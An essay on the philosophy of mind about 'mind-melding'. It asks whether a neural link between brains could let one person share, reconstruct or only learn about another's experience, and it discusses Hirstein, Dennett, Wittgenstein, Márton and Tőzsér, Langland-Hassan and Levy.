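# Mind-melding: could a neural link let one person experience what another brain or a machine experiences?

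## What a neural link is supposed to reveal, and three things it might do instead

Mind-melding is an imagined procedure named after the one in the television series *Star Trek*. It would connect a person's brain to another person's brain, or to an artificial system, so that the first person experienced what was going on in the other brain or system. It interests philosophers partly because the ordinary ways of studying a brain don't seem to reveal experience itself. In *Mindmelding*, William Hirstein (2008) gives the example of a woman looking at a blue sky. The scientists monitoring her brain can record many kinds of activity, but they will not detect anything blue.

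Suppose Ana looks at a ripe tomato in good light. Ben sits in another room with his eyes shut, and a cable runs from her brain to his. Nobody has told him about the tomato, but he says, "I see red." What has happened?

Ben may be seeing Ana's red, which is the natural answer. But he could say the same three words in several different situations, and in some of them he is hardly closer to Ana's experience than if she had sent him a photograph of the tomato.

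### Having an experience and knowing about one

When Ana looks at the tomato, there is something it is like for her to see it. This is called *phenomenal consciousness*, or "experience" for short. ("What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", a 1974 article by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, made the "what it is like" phrase famous.) A *subject* is whatever has an experience. Ana and Ben are separate subjects, at least before their brains are linked.

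Ana also knows her experience in a way that other people ordinarily don't. Bertrand Russell called this *acquaintance*. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, he wrote that we are acquainted with anything we are directly aware of, without inference or reliance on truths about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name credits him with introducing the idea to contemporary philosophy in an article two years earlier. When Russell looks at his table, for example, he is acquainted with the particular shade of brown he sees, and learning more facts about that shade would not make him know the colour itself any better. He knows the table only by description, as "the physical object which causes such-and-such sense-data", where sense-data are the colours, shapes and textures that appear to him.

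Russell thought we know other people's minds indirectly, as we know the table. He thought it obvious that we know immediately only what goes on in our own minds, and that we learn about other minds by perceiving bodies. So before the cable is in place, Ben can know Ana's experience only under a description, such as "the experience Ana is having in front of that tomato". To be acquainted with an experience is to know it by having it, without working it out from words, behaviour or measurements. A neural link is supposed to acquaint Ben with Ana's experience of red.

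An extreme case shows how much a description can leave out. In *Three Laws of Qualia* (1997), Ramachandran and Hirstein imagine a future scientist who knows everything about how the brain works but has no cones, the receptors in the eye that colour vision depends on. The parts of the scientist's brain that process colour are intact. The scientist could trace every signal from Ana's retina onwards and still never have seen red.

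"The same experience" is ambiguous, and much of the argument about Ben depends on this ambiguity. Liebesman begins *Types and Tokens* with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" and asks how many words it contains. There are two word types and four word tokens. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced these terms in 1906, and they also apply to mental states. Pain is one type, with many instances in one person and across people. If Ana glances away from the tomato and back again, she has two token experiences of one type. If Ben walks in and looks at the tomato, he has a third token, which is of the same type if their colour vision is alike. People have experiences of the same type all the time, without any cable. It would be extraordinary, though, for Ben to have Ana's *token*, the particular experience of red she is having at that moment.

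Types of experience can also be broad or narrow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, seeing a crimson patch and seeing a vermilion one have something in common with each other and with seeing strawberries and fire trucks, but each has a quality the other lacks. If the tomato looked crimson to Ana and the link gave Ben an experience of vermilion, his report "I see red" would still be true.

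### The parts of a link

Five things specify a link. The *source* is the brain or machine whose experience is in question, here Ana's brain. The *tap point* is where in the source the link picks up signals. A *translation layer*, made of equipment or software, converts those signals into a form the receiver's brain can use. The *landing point* is where they arrive in the receiver, Ben. The fifth is the *direction of flow*. Signals may run only from Ana to Ben or both ways, in which case Ben's brain can change the activity he is supposed to be learning about.

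Actual proposals fill in these parts very differently. Hirstein's has no translation layer. He imagines matching each nerve fibre to its nearest counterpart in the other brain, and expects the two brains to need a period of tuning before they work well together. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) describes a link whose landing point is the tongue. Electrodes record one person's neural activity and send it to another person's BrainPort, a device that delivers information as patterns of stimulation on the tongue. The second person would at first feel a tingle, whatever they eventually made of the signals.

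The tomato case depends most on where the link taps Ana's nervous system. Suppose first that it taps her optic nerve and sends the signals to Ben's visual system. Ben would then, as Hirstein puts it, literally see things through Ana's eyes. But this would not let him see her *experience*, because the link takes the signals before her brain has done anything with them. If an injury destroyed Ana's visual cortex but spared her eyes, she would lose her sight and Ben would go on seeing the tomato.

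If the tap is moved to the visual cortex, the signals carry the results of some of the processing Ana's brain has done. Hirstein's examples of this processing include filling in the blind spot, keeping an object's colour steady as the lighting changes, evening out the colour of a surface and sharpening edges. If the tap is far enough along, Ben might receive signals about a tomato whose colour Ana's brain has already corrected for the yellow light of a kitchen lamp. Whether he also receives an experience depends on whether the activity at the tap point is already an experience or only raw material for one. And if the signals arrive in Ben's visual cortex, his brain will process them again.

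The remaining place to tap is the nerve tracts that run from Ana's perceptual areas to her frontal lobes. The frontal lobes house most of the *executive processes*, which attend to perceptual representations, check them and use them to plan and act. A link here can leave Ana's representation of the tomato at the back of her head and give Ben's executive processes access to it alongside hers. Unlike the other taps, this one makes it plausible that Ben has the very experience Ana is having, but only if the experience resides in the perceptual areas and the frontal lobes merely use it. Ramachandran and Hirstein note that a widely held view bases consciousness on the frontal processes themselves. If that view is right, this tap too gives Ben only ingredients for an experience, and his own frontal lobes help to make any red he sees.

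### Four accounts of what Ben has

Suppose the link works and Ben is sincere. One possibility is *sharing*, in which Ana's token experience of red belongs to Ben as well, while the two remain distinct subjects. Ben's claim to know Ana's experience directly would be true in the fullest sense, and he would be as good an authority on it as she is. Hirstein uses this equal authority to distinguish sharing from having a copy. If Ben had only a copy and they disagreed about the colour, Ana's word would have to count for much more, since she has the original.

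Even if Ben shared Ana's very experience, he could take it for a daydream of his own. Russell pointed out that a person can be acquainted with a thing without knowing that it fits a certain description. Before an election, for example, someone may well have met the candidate who will get the most votes without knowing who that will be. Similarly, Ben could have the experience without knowing that it is Ana's. He would have to learn that truth about it in some other way, such as by knowing where the cable goes.

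*Fusion* leaves nobody in Ben's position, because the link replaces the two subjects with a single new one that has both bodies and one experience of red. When Ben's mouth says "I see red," the "I" refers to the new subject, not to Ben. The new subject is certainly acquainted with the red, but the red is its own, so nobody has learned directly about anybody else. Hirstein similarly says that taking on another person's whole conscious state at once would be a case of "me becoming you" and not of me knowing you. *TAME* treats fusion as a matter of degree. On its view, the parts of a single brain already work together as one self, and biology or technology could extend that arrangement across two people to any extent.

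The least exotic account is *reconstruction*. Signals cross the link, and Ben's brain makes a separate experience out of them, much as it does with signals from his own eyes. There are then two tokens of red, one for each subject. Ben is acquainted with his own, but he knows Ana's as "the experience that is causing this one through the cable", which is how Russell knew his table. This could still be very good knowledge. If the link were faithful, Ben would learn more about Ana's red than she could tell him in words. But Ben can't tell from having the experience whether the link is faithful.

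Daniel Dennett (1988) shows how awkward that question is with a thought experiment in *Quining Qualia*. A machine feeds another person's visual experience into Dennett's brain. With his eyes closed, he can report everything the other person is looking at, except that he sees the sky as yellow and the grass as red. A technician then pulls out the machine's plug, turns it 180 degrees and reinserts it, and Dennett now reports a blue sky and green grass. Dennett argues that the only way to decide which orientation is correct is to adjust the plug until the two people's reports agree, but those reports were all anyone had to go on before the machine existed. In the tomato case, the translation layer plays the role of the plug. If an engineer tunes that layer until Ben says "red" whenever Ana does, their agreement is a result of the tuning and isn't evidence that their experiences match.

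In the last case, the *null result*, Ben gains information but feels nothing. The word "red" occurs to him, or he guesses the colour correctly every time. If he says "I see", he is speaking loosely, because he knows the colour only by description, as he would if he had read it off a screen. Dennett's essay describes a machine in roughly this condition, which analyses a sample of wine and types out a verdict ("a flamboyant and velvety Pinot"). Most people feel sure that it could beat any human taster without having the experience a human has when tasting wine.

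Dennett describes that machine to attack the intuition. He denies that experience has any special private quality beyond the information a state carries and the reactions it produces. If he is right, there couldn't be a Ben who feels nothing but matches a Ben with a reconstructed red in every reaction. Someone who agrees with Dennett will therefore count fewer possible outcomes than someone who doesn't. The disagreement is hard to settle by building the link, since the two Bens would by definition behave alike.

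### From Locke to the laboratory

This worry is at least as old as John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and both could tell the flowers apart. Locke wrote that nobody could discover the difference, "because one Man's Mind could not pass into another Man's Body" to perceive the appearances that the other man's organs produced. He raised the case to argue that neither man's ideas would be false, but in passing he dismissed as impossible something very like the experiment with Ana and Ben.

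How much a link must do to meet Locke's challenge depends on where the two men differ. Tapping the optic nerve might reveal a difference in their eyes. But if the difference is in their brains, the tap would not reveal it, because one man would receive only the signals from the other's eyes.

Locke was also too quick to say that nobody could find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that colours are not arranged symmetrically, because yellows are most vivid when fairly light, while blues and reds are most vivid when darker. Someone who saw every hue as its opposite, but was otherwise normal, would say that the most vivid blues were lighter than the most vivid yellows, which would reveal the swap. Philosophers still disagree about whether a subtler swap could escape every test. Either way, the testers would be inferring that two people's experiences differ, which is knowledge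 by description.

The devices come from fiction. *Star Trek* first showed a mind meld, a kind of telepathy by touch, in an episode broadcast in November 1966. Hirstein describes Mr. Spock as merging his consciousness with the other person's, which sounds most like fusion. In William Gibson's 1977 story *Fragments of a Hologram Rose*, people play back recordings of others' sensory experience, and the films *Brainstorm* (1983), which Dennett's case alludes to, and *Strange Days* feature similar recorders. A recording cannot let anyone share an experience in the sense defined above, because the original token is over by the time the viewer puts on the headset. Playback can at most produce another token of the same type.

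More recently, Hirstein has proposed connecting one person's perceptual areas to another's frontal lobes, drawing on the known anatomy of the tracts between these regions. *A workable solution to the problem of other minds* (2015), a Qualia Computing blog post, recommends connecting brains to test whether another entity is conscious at all. It criticises the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, because an elaborate chatbot with no unified experience could probably pass it. The proposed bridge would be modelled on the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a brain.

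According to *Mine or Yours?* (2026), a study of language models that pass internal states to one another, interfaces between human brains have so far carried only simple signals, most of them binary, and deeper connections remain proposals. A binary signal could tell Ben whether Ana was looking at something red.

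## Whether an experience can belong to only one subject

Many philosophers would rule out sharing before anyone had laid a cable, because they take experiences to be private.

"Private" can mean two things. *Privacy of access* means that only Ana can know her experience directly. *Privacy of ownership* means that her particular experience of red can't belong to anyone else. The logician Gottlob Frege asserted privacy of ownership in 1918: "No other person has my pain." Márton and Tőzsér (2016), in *Physicalism and the Privacy of Conscious Experience*, distinguish this from Frege's weaker claim that a pain can't exist without somebody to feel it. The weaker claim requires every experience to have at least one owner but allows it to have two.

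Even if an experience can belong to only one person, it doesn't follow that only that person can have access to it. *Are pains owner-individuated particulars?*, a book chapter on Wittgenstein, describes the picture behind this inference, in which a pain is an object inside a mind that nobody can move or share, so only the owner of that mind can get at it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny accepts as a grammatical triviality that nobody else can have my pain, but denies that this is why nobody else can know of it. Ana's walk to the shops also belongs to her, yet anyone at a window can watch it. Márton and Tőzsér note that some philosophers don't think the way an experience belongs to its subject is specific to the mental, since a person's laughter and state of health belong to her in the same way.

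Inferring ownership from access is no safer. Even if only Ana can know her experience directly, it follows that only she can own it only if whoever owns an experience can know it directly. But people may well have experiences that they fail to notice, and a second owner could have Ana's experience without noticing it.

### The privacy argument

Hirstein sets out an argument that the privacy of conscious states shows the mind isn't physical. It holds that no physical states are private and all conscious states are private, so no conscious states are physical. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a materialist (someone who thinks conscious states are physical) has to deny one of them. Rorty (1965) set out to defend the identity theory, on which mental events are brain events, against the objection that privacy is essential to mental events. He thought most people regarded this objection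 as fatal to the theory.

If "private" only means "having a single owner", then Ana's walk looks like a private physical event, and the claim that no physical state is private is false. The argument is stronger if "private" means "accessible to only one subject". Hirstein motivates it this way, on the grounds that all other known physical states are open to many observers and conscious states don't seem to be.

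John Searle holds that some physical states are private. He thinks conscious states are a special kind of physical state. Only one person can experience each of them directly, and they can't exist apart from that person's awareness of them. Hirstein objects that this adds a new category to the world mainly because philosophers have run out of other ideas. But conscious states might really be that odd, so his objection doesn't refute Searle. If Searle is right, Ben can't be aware of Ana's red, because it doesn't exist apart from her awareness of it.

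Hirstein also lists Thomas Nagel, who is not a materialist, among the believers in privacy. Nagel wrote in 1974 that every subjective phenomenon is essentially connected with "a single point of view", which a physical theory seems bound to abandon. But he said in the same article that he did not mean the privacy of an experience to its possessor. A point of view in his sense is a type, and one human being can often take up another's, though he doubted that we could take up a bat's. The passage therefore counts against physical theories of experience much more than against a link between two people with similar brains.

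Dennett instead denies that conscious states are private. He thinks we can learn everything significant about them through outside investigation and long, careful interviews. Hirstein replies that anyone who has tried to describe a dream knows how much a report can miss, and complains that Dennett makes other minds knowable by reducing what there is to know. Hirstein also rejects the privacy claim, but because he thinks a link could give Ben more than a report would. His argument depends on separating the brain's executive processes from the perceptual representations they use.

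Colin McGinn, who later made a splicing proposal of his own, thought in 1999 that the whole problem was beyond us. Dogs will never understand calculus, and human minds presumably have limits too. If your friend is staring at something green, McGinn wrote, you can't look at her and see the "greeniness" of her experience, and no instrument or change to ourselves would help. He compared the hope of extending introspection or perception that far to tinkering with the sense of touch until it gave us perceptions of colour. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because colour is the wrong kind of thing for touch to detect, whereas Ben can already be aware of his own experiences of red. The link is supposed to let him use that ability on somebody else's experience.

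### A fact or a rule of language?

Ludwig Wittgenstein suspected that "Only I can have my pain" expresses a rule for using words such as "the same pain", although it sounds like a fact about pains. His *Blue Book* (published online by the Wittgenstein Project), which he dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933–34, describes several cases that resemble early designs for a neural link.

Wittgenstein imagined a man who, with his eyes shut, feels a pain that he would place in his left hand. Asked to touch the painful spot, the man reaches out with his right hand, looks, and finds that he is touching his neighbour's hand. So it is at least conceivable that one person could feel pain in another person's body. Wittgenstein saw that someone who believes pains are private could accept this and would reply, "I may have toothache in another man's tooth, but not his toothache."

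Wittgenstein imagined an operation that connects the nerves and tendons of two men's arms to a single hand, which a wasp then stings. Both men cry out and make the same face, and their descriptions of the pain agree. Someone might still insist that there are two pains, because each man's pain is his own. According to Wittgenstein, this person has only declined to use the phrase "the same pain" of two people, and hasn't noticed any further feature of the situation. We could equally decide that two books never have the same colour, because each has its own, but we would learn nothing about the books by doing so.

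Wittgenstein added that being able to anaesthetise one man while the other still hurt would be no reason to think there were two pains. He didn't explain why, but a joint bank account is still one account even though one of its holders can leave it.

What we could expect a neural link to show depends on whether the ownership claim states a practical impossibility or a logical one. Three men can't sit side by side on a bench a yard long, but they could on a longer one. Three lengths of eighteen inches can't fit end to end into three feet, whatever anyone builds. If the ownership claim is like the first case, engineers might find a way round it. If it is like the second, no cable could overcome it, but it also wouldn't describe anything preventing Ben from having an experience just like Ana's. Whatever the cable did for him, we would have to call the result "Ben's red, which is exactly like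 Ana's".

I'm not entirely free to choose my rules for counting pains, however, because some rules connect with things we can find out. Wittgenstein gives the example of chairs. It makes sense to say that two people saw different but exactly similar chairs, because we can discover that one chair was in London and the other in Cambridge. In a passage of the later *Philosophical Investigations*, reproduced in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, he asks what counts as a criterion of identity for pains. Someone who counted experiences by counting the brain processes responsible for them would have an answer, and would treat "one red or two?" as partly a question about anatomy.

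In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson held that a particular experience owes its identity to the person whose experience it is. Ayer's *The Concept of a Person* (1963) sets out Strawson's argument against a rival view, the "no-ownership" theory. On that theory, an experience is mine only in the sense that it depends causally on the state of a certain body, and it is a contingent fact that all my experiences depend on this body and not another. Strawson asked how the theorist picks out "my experiences". If they are just the ones that depend on this body, then the supposedly contingent fact is only that the experiences that depend on this body depend on this body. The theory undermines itself because that is true whatever happens.

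Ayer agrees that we ordinarily identify experiences by the people who have them, but he points out that this is circular if a person is nothing more than a collection of experiences. Strawson avoids this circularity by treating the idea of a person as basic, which means it can't be analyzed as a body plus a mind or as a bundle of experiences.

Even if Strawson is right that we can pick out experiences only by reference to persons, it doesn't follow that an experience has only one owner. I can pick out a child as Ana's, and the child may be Ben's as well. To exclude sharing, Strawson needs the stronger principle that two people can never have one and the same experience, which is the point in dispute. And a physicalist needn't identify experiences by persons at all. As Ayer explains, someone who holds that statements about a person's experiences are equivalent to statements about that person's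 body can identify the experiences through the body. This raises the question of what happens when two people share the relevant part of a body.

### Mary, Juliette and one physical basis

Márton and Tőzsér built two thought experiments around the question of whether an experience can belong to only one subject. In one, Mary has damage to the parts of her brain responsible for lower back pain, so surgeons wire her nerves to the brain of a healthy woman, Juliette. When something pinches a nerve in Mary's back, the signal travels to the parts of Juliette's brain that handle lower back pain, and then to the regions of both brains that would normally receive such signals. Mary feels her back pain through Juliette's brain, and Juliette feels it too.

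In the other version, both women have the same damage, and surgeons give them a single implant that does the work of the missing parts. A pinched nerve in Mary's back sends a signal to the implant, which passes it to both brains, and both women feel lower back pain.

The argument depends on the claim that, in these stories, every physical thing responsible for Mary's pain is also responsible for Juliette's. If a pain is identical to the physical process responsible for it, then Mary's pain and Juliette's are both identical to the same process, and therefore to each other. So the two women share a single pain.

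Márton and Tőzsér try to make their argument apply to every kind of physicalist. Some physicalists deny that pain is a single type of brain process, since a very different creature might also feel pain. Márton and Tőzsér argue that these physicalists still identify each particular pain with a particular physical process, and that there is only one such process in this case. Other physicalists think that what someone experiences depends partly on things outside the head. They might say that there are two pains, because Mary's is about her own back and Juliette's is about hers. Márton and Tőzsér answer that neither woman has access to this difference, since each would describe the pain as "my lower back hurts".

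Márton and Tőzsér also extend the argument to property dualists, who think that experiences are non-physical properties tied to the brain by laws of nature. A property dualist can say that one physical process gives rise to two pains, one for each woman. Because the same laws apply to both women, the two pains would be exactly alike. Márton and Tőzsér reply that anyone who allows this must also allow that a single person with backache might have two indistinguishable pains at once, or 454,627 of them. They call this extravagant rather than impossible.

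Márton and Tőzsér conclude that physicalists, and property dualists too, must give up privacy of ownership. They can treat it as a side effect of anatomy, because the neural networks responsible for one person's experiences don't usually extend into anyone else. Anyone who wants to keep it must become a substance dualist and hold that experiences are states of an immaterial mind. Márton and Tőzsér don't say which to choose. On the substance dualist's view, a cable could at most cause a second, separate experience of red in Ben's mind.

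I think the dilemma is weaker than this makes it sound, first because the women's pains may not have exactly the same basis. Márton and Tőzsér argue that they do because the brain is modular, meaning that a given experience needs only certain parts of the brain and their connections. They cite Phineas Gage, who kept many of his mental abilities after an accident destroyed much of his left frontal lobe. His case shows that those abilities didn't need the lost tissue, but not that a conscious pain needs only the regions that Mary and Juliette share. In both stories the signal also reaches parts of each brain that the other woman lacks. If those parts help to make the pain conscious, as they would on views that base consciousness on frontal processes, the bases of the two pains overlap but aren't identical. Márton and Tőzsér concede in a footnote that if some central region is necessary for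 every experience, the women would have to share that too, which makes the case less plausible.

The same difficulty affects their reply to the objection that, if Mary were an elite soldier with a very high pain threshold, her pain would be milder than Juliette's and therefore a different pain. They answer that a physicalist can't suppose that Mary's threshold survives the operation, because it would then depend on no particular state of her brain. But it could depend on a part of her brain that the surgeons left alone. They deal better with the objection that the pains belong to different streams of consciousness. Nothing obvious prevents one experience from being part of two streams, as a stretch of road can be part of two routes.

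A physicalist can also keep privacy of ownership by counting experiences differently. Some philosophers take an event to be a particular subject's having a property at a time. On that view, Mary's being in pain and Juliette's being in pain are two events because they have different subjects, even if one physical process underlies both. The reply about 454,627 pains doesn't work against this view, because one subject's being in pain at one time is only one event. But privacy of ownership then looks very much like Wittgenstein's rule about the word "same". It requires us to count two pains in the stung hand, but we learn nothing else from it about what the two men feel.

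### Mistaking whose experience it is

Suppose Ben says "I see red" based on the signal he receives through the cable. Could he be right that someone is seeing red but wrong that he is the one seeing it?

In ordinary life, it seems that I can't correctly notice a pain from the inside and be mistaken only about whose pain it is. I can mistake an itch for a pain, or see a sunburnt arm in a tangle of limbs on a beach and wrongly think it is mine. But Wittgenstein thought it would be nonsensical to ask someone who complains of pain whether he is sure that he is the one who has it. In 1968 Sydney Shoemaker gave the idea its usual name, *immunity to error through misidentification*. A judgement that a thing has some property is immune in this way if it can't be false simply because the person making it has mistaken something else for that thing.

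A neural link could clearly lead someone to make mistakes about her own body. Salje (2017), in *Crossed wires about crossed wires*, considers a person who is connected to someone else's body and has bodily sensations that feel like ordinary awareness of her own. She might well judge that her legs are crossed when the crossed legs are the other person's. It is harder to see how she could be mistaken in judging that she is having a certain experience, but Langland-Hassan (2015), in *Introspective Misidentification*, argues that this is possible too.

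Imagining telepathy doesn't show that someone can be wrong about whose experience he is having. Langland-Hassan describes a detective, Kruno, who can tune in to the visual experience of kidnapped children. In a bar, his powers switch on without his knowing it, and he thinks, "I see a suspicious man." In fact a kidnapped child sees the man, and Kruno has his own visual experience, a copy of the child's. He mistakes this experience for seeing, so he is wrong about what kind of state he is in, not about whose state it is.

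A real counterexample needs a single token experience, so Langland-Hassan turns to Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains are connected by a bridge of neural tissue. Suppose that Tatiana is looking at a toy pony and that her experience exists only in her visual cortex, but that the bridge lets Krista's introspective processes contact it directly. In a distracted moment Krista thinks, "I am having a visual experience as of a toy pony." If the experience is Tatiana's alone, Krista has identified it correctly but got the owner wrong. Langland-Hassan claims only that this mistake is logically possible, not that the twins have ever made it. The case also assumes that introspection is distinct from the experience it reveals, which Shoemaker denied.

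The obvious objection is that the experience becomes Krista's as soon as she is aware of it in this way. Langland-Hassan calls this principle "Midas Touch" and thinks we have no good reason to believe it. People own many mental states they can't introspect, such as suppressed beliefs, so something other than introspection must be enough to make a state one's own. He suggests that a state is one's own if it occurs in one's brain and has some interaction with the rest of one's mind. Close and reliable integration with one's other mental states might also be enough. But if the bridge works only now and then, a single glimpse of Tatiana's pony meets neither condition.

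Langland-Hassan rejects the argument that if the pony contributes to what things are like for Krista, then she is having the experience. He says it begs the question, because the issue is whether one can have an experience that isn't in one's own mind. I find this hard to accept for pain. He grants that Krista might feel a pain that isn't hers, and that we would then have a duty to her to stop it. If the pain hurts her and we owe it to her to end it, it isn't clear what we deny by saying it isn't hers, except that it is located in her brain. His argument does show that "mine" can mean "in my brain" or "felt by me", and that a link could make an experience mine in one sense but not the other. Someone who says "I see red" could be wrong about whose experience it is in the first sense, but it is much harder to see how they could be wrong in the second.

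If Langland-Hassan is right, Ana's experience of red could be private in the sense that it belonged only to her, even if Ben had access to it through direct awareness.

*Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, an article in the journal *Synthese*, defends nearly the opposite combination. It assumes for the sake of argument that the Hogan twins share a single headache. Each twin can be justified in believing "I am in pain" from the headache alone. But Tatiana's justification for believing that *Krista* is in pain also depends on a background belief, roughly that when one of them hurts, the other usually does too. If Tatiana learned that the connection had become unreliable, she would lose her reason to think that Krista is in pain, but not her reason to think that she herself is.

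The same goes for Ben. If an engineer tells him that the cable has been picking up stray signals all morning, he has more reason to doubt that Ana sees red, but no more reason to doubt that he sees red himself, even if the red really is Ana's.

Hirstein is more hopeful that the experience itself would give Ben a clue. He expects a person in Ben's position to be aware that the experience is in some important sense not his own, and to feel an odd lack of control over it. Closer to Truth's *Hirstein's Mindmelding* gives an example of what such a person might say to the other, "Did you know you are color blind?" But the feeling that an experience isn't one's own can be wrong. Langland-Hassan mentions people with schizophrenia who report that someone else has put thoughts into their minds, and a stroke patient who attributed the sensations in her own hand to her niece. So Ben might feel that an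 experience of red wasn't his when it was entirely his own. He could ask Ana to shut her eyes and see whether the red went away, but it would go away just as quickly if his own brain had been producing it from her signals.

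## Joining one person's frontal lobes to another's perceptual areas

Ben can't tell by introspection whose red he is experiencing. Hirstein bases his argument that it could be Ana's on anatomy and on an operation that would connect Ben's executive processes to her perceptions.

### What the back and the front of the brain do

In 2008 Hirstein placed conscious perceptual representations in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the sides and towards the back of the brain. According to Kaj Sotala's *Book review* (2013), his 2012 book proposed that the temporal lobes hold the final stage of these representations, when the brain has finished preparing them for use. We need the executive processes of the prefrontal lobes, behind the forehead, when habit isn't enough. For example, the book says that finishing college takes a lot of executive control, while grabbing a beer takes none.

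The proposal requires that a perception can be conscious without passing through the prefrontal cortex. Hirstein cites the neuroscientists Miller and Cohen, who call this region's function "modulatory rather than transmissive". On their account, signals travel from the senses to action through other areas, and the prefrontal cortex influences which path they take. Hirstein also describes patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, a frontal area involved in executive control. They seem awake but don't respond to anything. Those who recover say they perceived what was happening and understood the doctors' requests, but had no impetus to act. This suggests that perception can survive the loss of the will to act, but it doesn't show that perception can survive without any executive processes, because these patients had lost only some of them and took in enough to remember it later.

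Hirstein thinks the executive processes also produce our sense of being a self at a given moment. He points out that we say "I decided" or "I stopped myself" when these processes are active, but "it occurred to me" when a thought just turns up. This is weak evidence, since we also say "I itch", and itching takes no planning. But identifying the self with these processes matters to the proposal because, if "Ben" refers to Ben's executive processes, then connecting them to Ana's perception puts Ben himself in touch with it.

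One objection is that this puts a little man in the frontal lobes to watch what the rest of the brain displays. Hirstein replies that each executive process does only one job and can't do what a whole person can, which is why the brain has to prepare perceptions for these processes so thoroughly.

### The operation

The main bundles of nerve fibres that already join the two regions are the superior longitudinal fasciculus, the inferior fronto-occipital fasciculus and the uncinate fasciculus. They contain millions of fibres and carry signals in both directions. Hirstein notes that people with schizophrenia who hear voices have marked differences in a related tract. This suggests that these connections affect what people experience, but it doesn't show at which end of the tract the experience occurs.

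Hirstein asks us to imagine pulling Ana's temporal lobes away from the rest of her brain, stretching all their connections so that the connections are visible. Surgeons then add a branch to each tract. The original tract still runs to Ana's prefrontal cortex, and the branch runs to Ben's, where the surgeons join each fibre to its nearest counterpart.

They would also have to make *binding* possible, the process by which the brain joins separate activities into a single conscious state. Different brain areas process the tomato's colour and shape, but Ana sees one red, round thing. Hirstein distinguishes five levels of binding. At the lowest, signals from many sensory neurons combine into one feature of an object. At the highest, a representation of the whole scene combines with emotions and executive processes into a full mental event. He says most theorists think that brain areas bind by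 oscillating in step, typically at about 40 cycles a second. For Ana's perceptions to bind with Ben's executive processes, the surgeons would need to add many of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

Ana and Ben might interfere with each other, since two sets of executive processes would be manipulating the same representation. Hirstein suggests blocking the influence of one person's frontal lobes, at least at first, or letting Ana and Ben take turns.

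His paper describes more than one operation. In the main text, the surgeons branch Ana's tracts, as described above. In the abstract, they cut the fibres between her perceptual areas and her own prefrontal cortex, and connect those areas to Ben's prefrontal cortex instead. An illustration shows a cut in the *receiver's* brain, between his frontal lobes and his own perceptual areas.

Cutting Ben's tracts rules out the possibility that he is reconstructing Ana's experience rather than sharing it. If they were intact, signals from Ana could reach his frontal lobes, travel back along his own tracts and prompt his visual areas to produce their own red. Cutting Ana's tracts has no such benefit, and it would leave her unable to attend to her own perception, so Ben might be the only person aware of it. The best version for sharing therefore branches Ana's tracts and cuts Ben's.

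### An original, but only part of it

Hirstein's claim that Ben would have the original, not a copy, follows from where the surgeons make the connection. Ana's brain would hold the only representation of the tomato, and both her executive processes and Ben's would be in contact with it.

Ana's own frontal lobes reach her perceptions through a few centimetres of fibre, and nobody concludes from this that she has only a copy of her own experience. Someone might object that Ben is only in contact with signals that come down a fibre, as he would be with any other cable, but it isn't clear why a longer fibre should leave him with only a copy. This argument fails if the frontal lobes build part of the experience, since Ana's and Ben's would then each build their own part.

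Ben couldn't have Ana's whole conscious state without becoming her, because it includes her executive processes. But he might experience the tomato as she does without having her deliberations about whether to put it in a salad. Hirstein considers this enough, because his opponents say that no one can experience *any* part of another person's conscious state. Ben would learn what red is like for Ana without learning what it is like to be her. Similarly, a doctor could listen to a patient's tinnitus instead of relying on a description of it.

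It is harder to say exactly how much of Ana's experience Ben could have. Sotala suggests that the brain may also prepare emotions for the executive processes, as summaries of many unconscious judgements about a situation. If so, and if Ana finds tomatoes slightly disgusting, Ben might receive some of her disgust along with the red and use it in making his own decisions.

### Being conscious and being conscious of

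You probably weren't aware of the feeling of your shoes until you read this sentence. Hirstein would say that the feeling was conscious all along, but that you weren't conscious *of* it. On his view, you are conscious of a state only if your executive processes stand in the right causal relation to it, and the main such relation is attention. He also counts the unattended parts of the visual field as part of a conscious state, even though experiments show that people can't report the information in them.

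The proposal depends on this distinction. For Ben's executive processes to connect to a conscious state, Ana's red must be conscious regardless of what anyone's executive processes do with it. If Searle is right that the red can't exist apart from Ana's awareness of it, the surgeons have nothing conscious to connect Ben to.

In his book Hirstein accepts some odd consequences of the distinction. Ben could be aware of a conscious state in Ana's brain that Ana herself will never be aware of. The philosopher Neil Levy, reviewing the book, takes Hirstein to hold that the right oscillations in a petri dish would be a conscious state with no subject. Frege's weaker claim about pain, that there must be somebody to feel it, would then be false. It is also hard to see why we should call such a state an experience, if an experience is a state that there is something it is like *for a subject* to be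 in. Perhaps it would only be something that could become an experience if it had a subject.

The shoe example doesn't show whether the feeling was conscious before you attended to it, because you would find a feeling there now even if your attention had just made it conscious.

### Four objections from Levy

Levy's objections target this weakness. Hirstein holds that bound representations *are* conscious states, but Levy points to evidence of binding without consciousness. People become conscious of pictures of incongruous scenes sooner than pictures of ordinary scenes. Apparently the brain combines the elements of the scene and detects that they don't fit before the person is conscious of the picture.

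Hirstein could answer that only the highest level of binding makes a state conscious, but that level involves the executive processes, which he needs to leave out. A better answer, which Levy anticipates, is that both kinds of picture are conscious before people can report them, and the incongruous ones just become reportable sooner. This is consistent with the evidence, but it means giving up the close connection between consciousness and report that most neuroscientists assume.

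Levy then argues that Hirstein must show why we should give up that connection. The same evidence fits a rival view that keeps it, on which bound representations become conscious only when executive processes gain access to them. Levy seems right about where the burden of proof lies, but the rival view may not rule out sharing. If access merely *makes* Ana's representation conscious, her frontal lobes and Ben's could both do this to the same representation, just as switches at either end of a hallway can turn on the same light. The rival view excludes sharing only if the access is itself part of the experience, since Ana's access and Ben's are two different events.

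Levy's next objection is that the frontal lobes also send signals back to the perceptual areas, and there is evidence that a person's attitudes alter what they perceive. So Ben might change Ana's red by gaining access to it. The two would then be unlike an art expert and a child looking at the same painting, because what they perceived would change depending on who was perceiving it.

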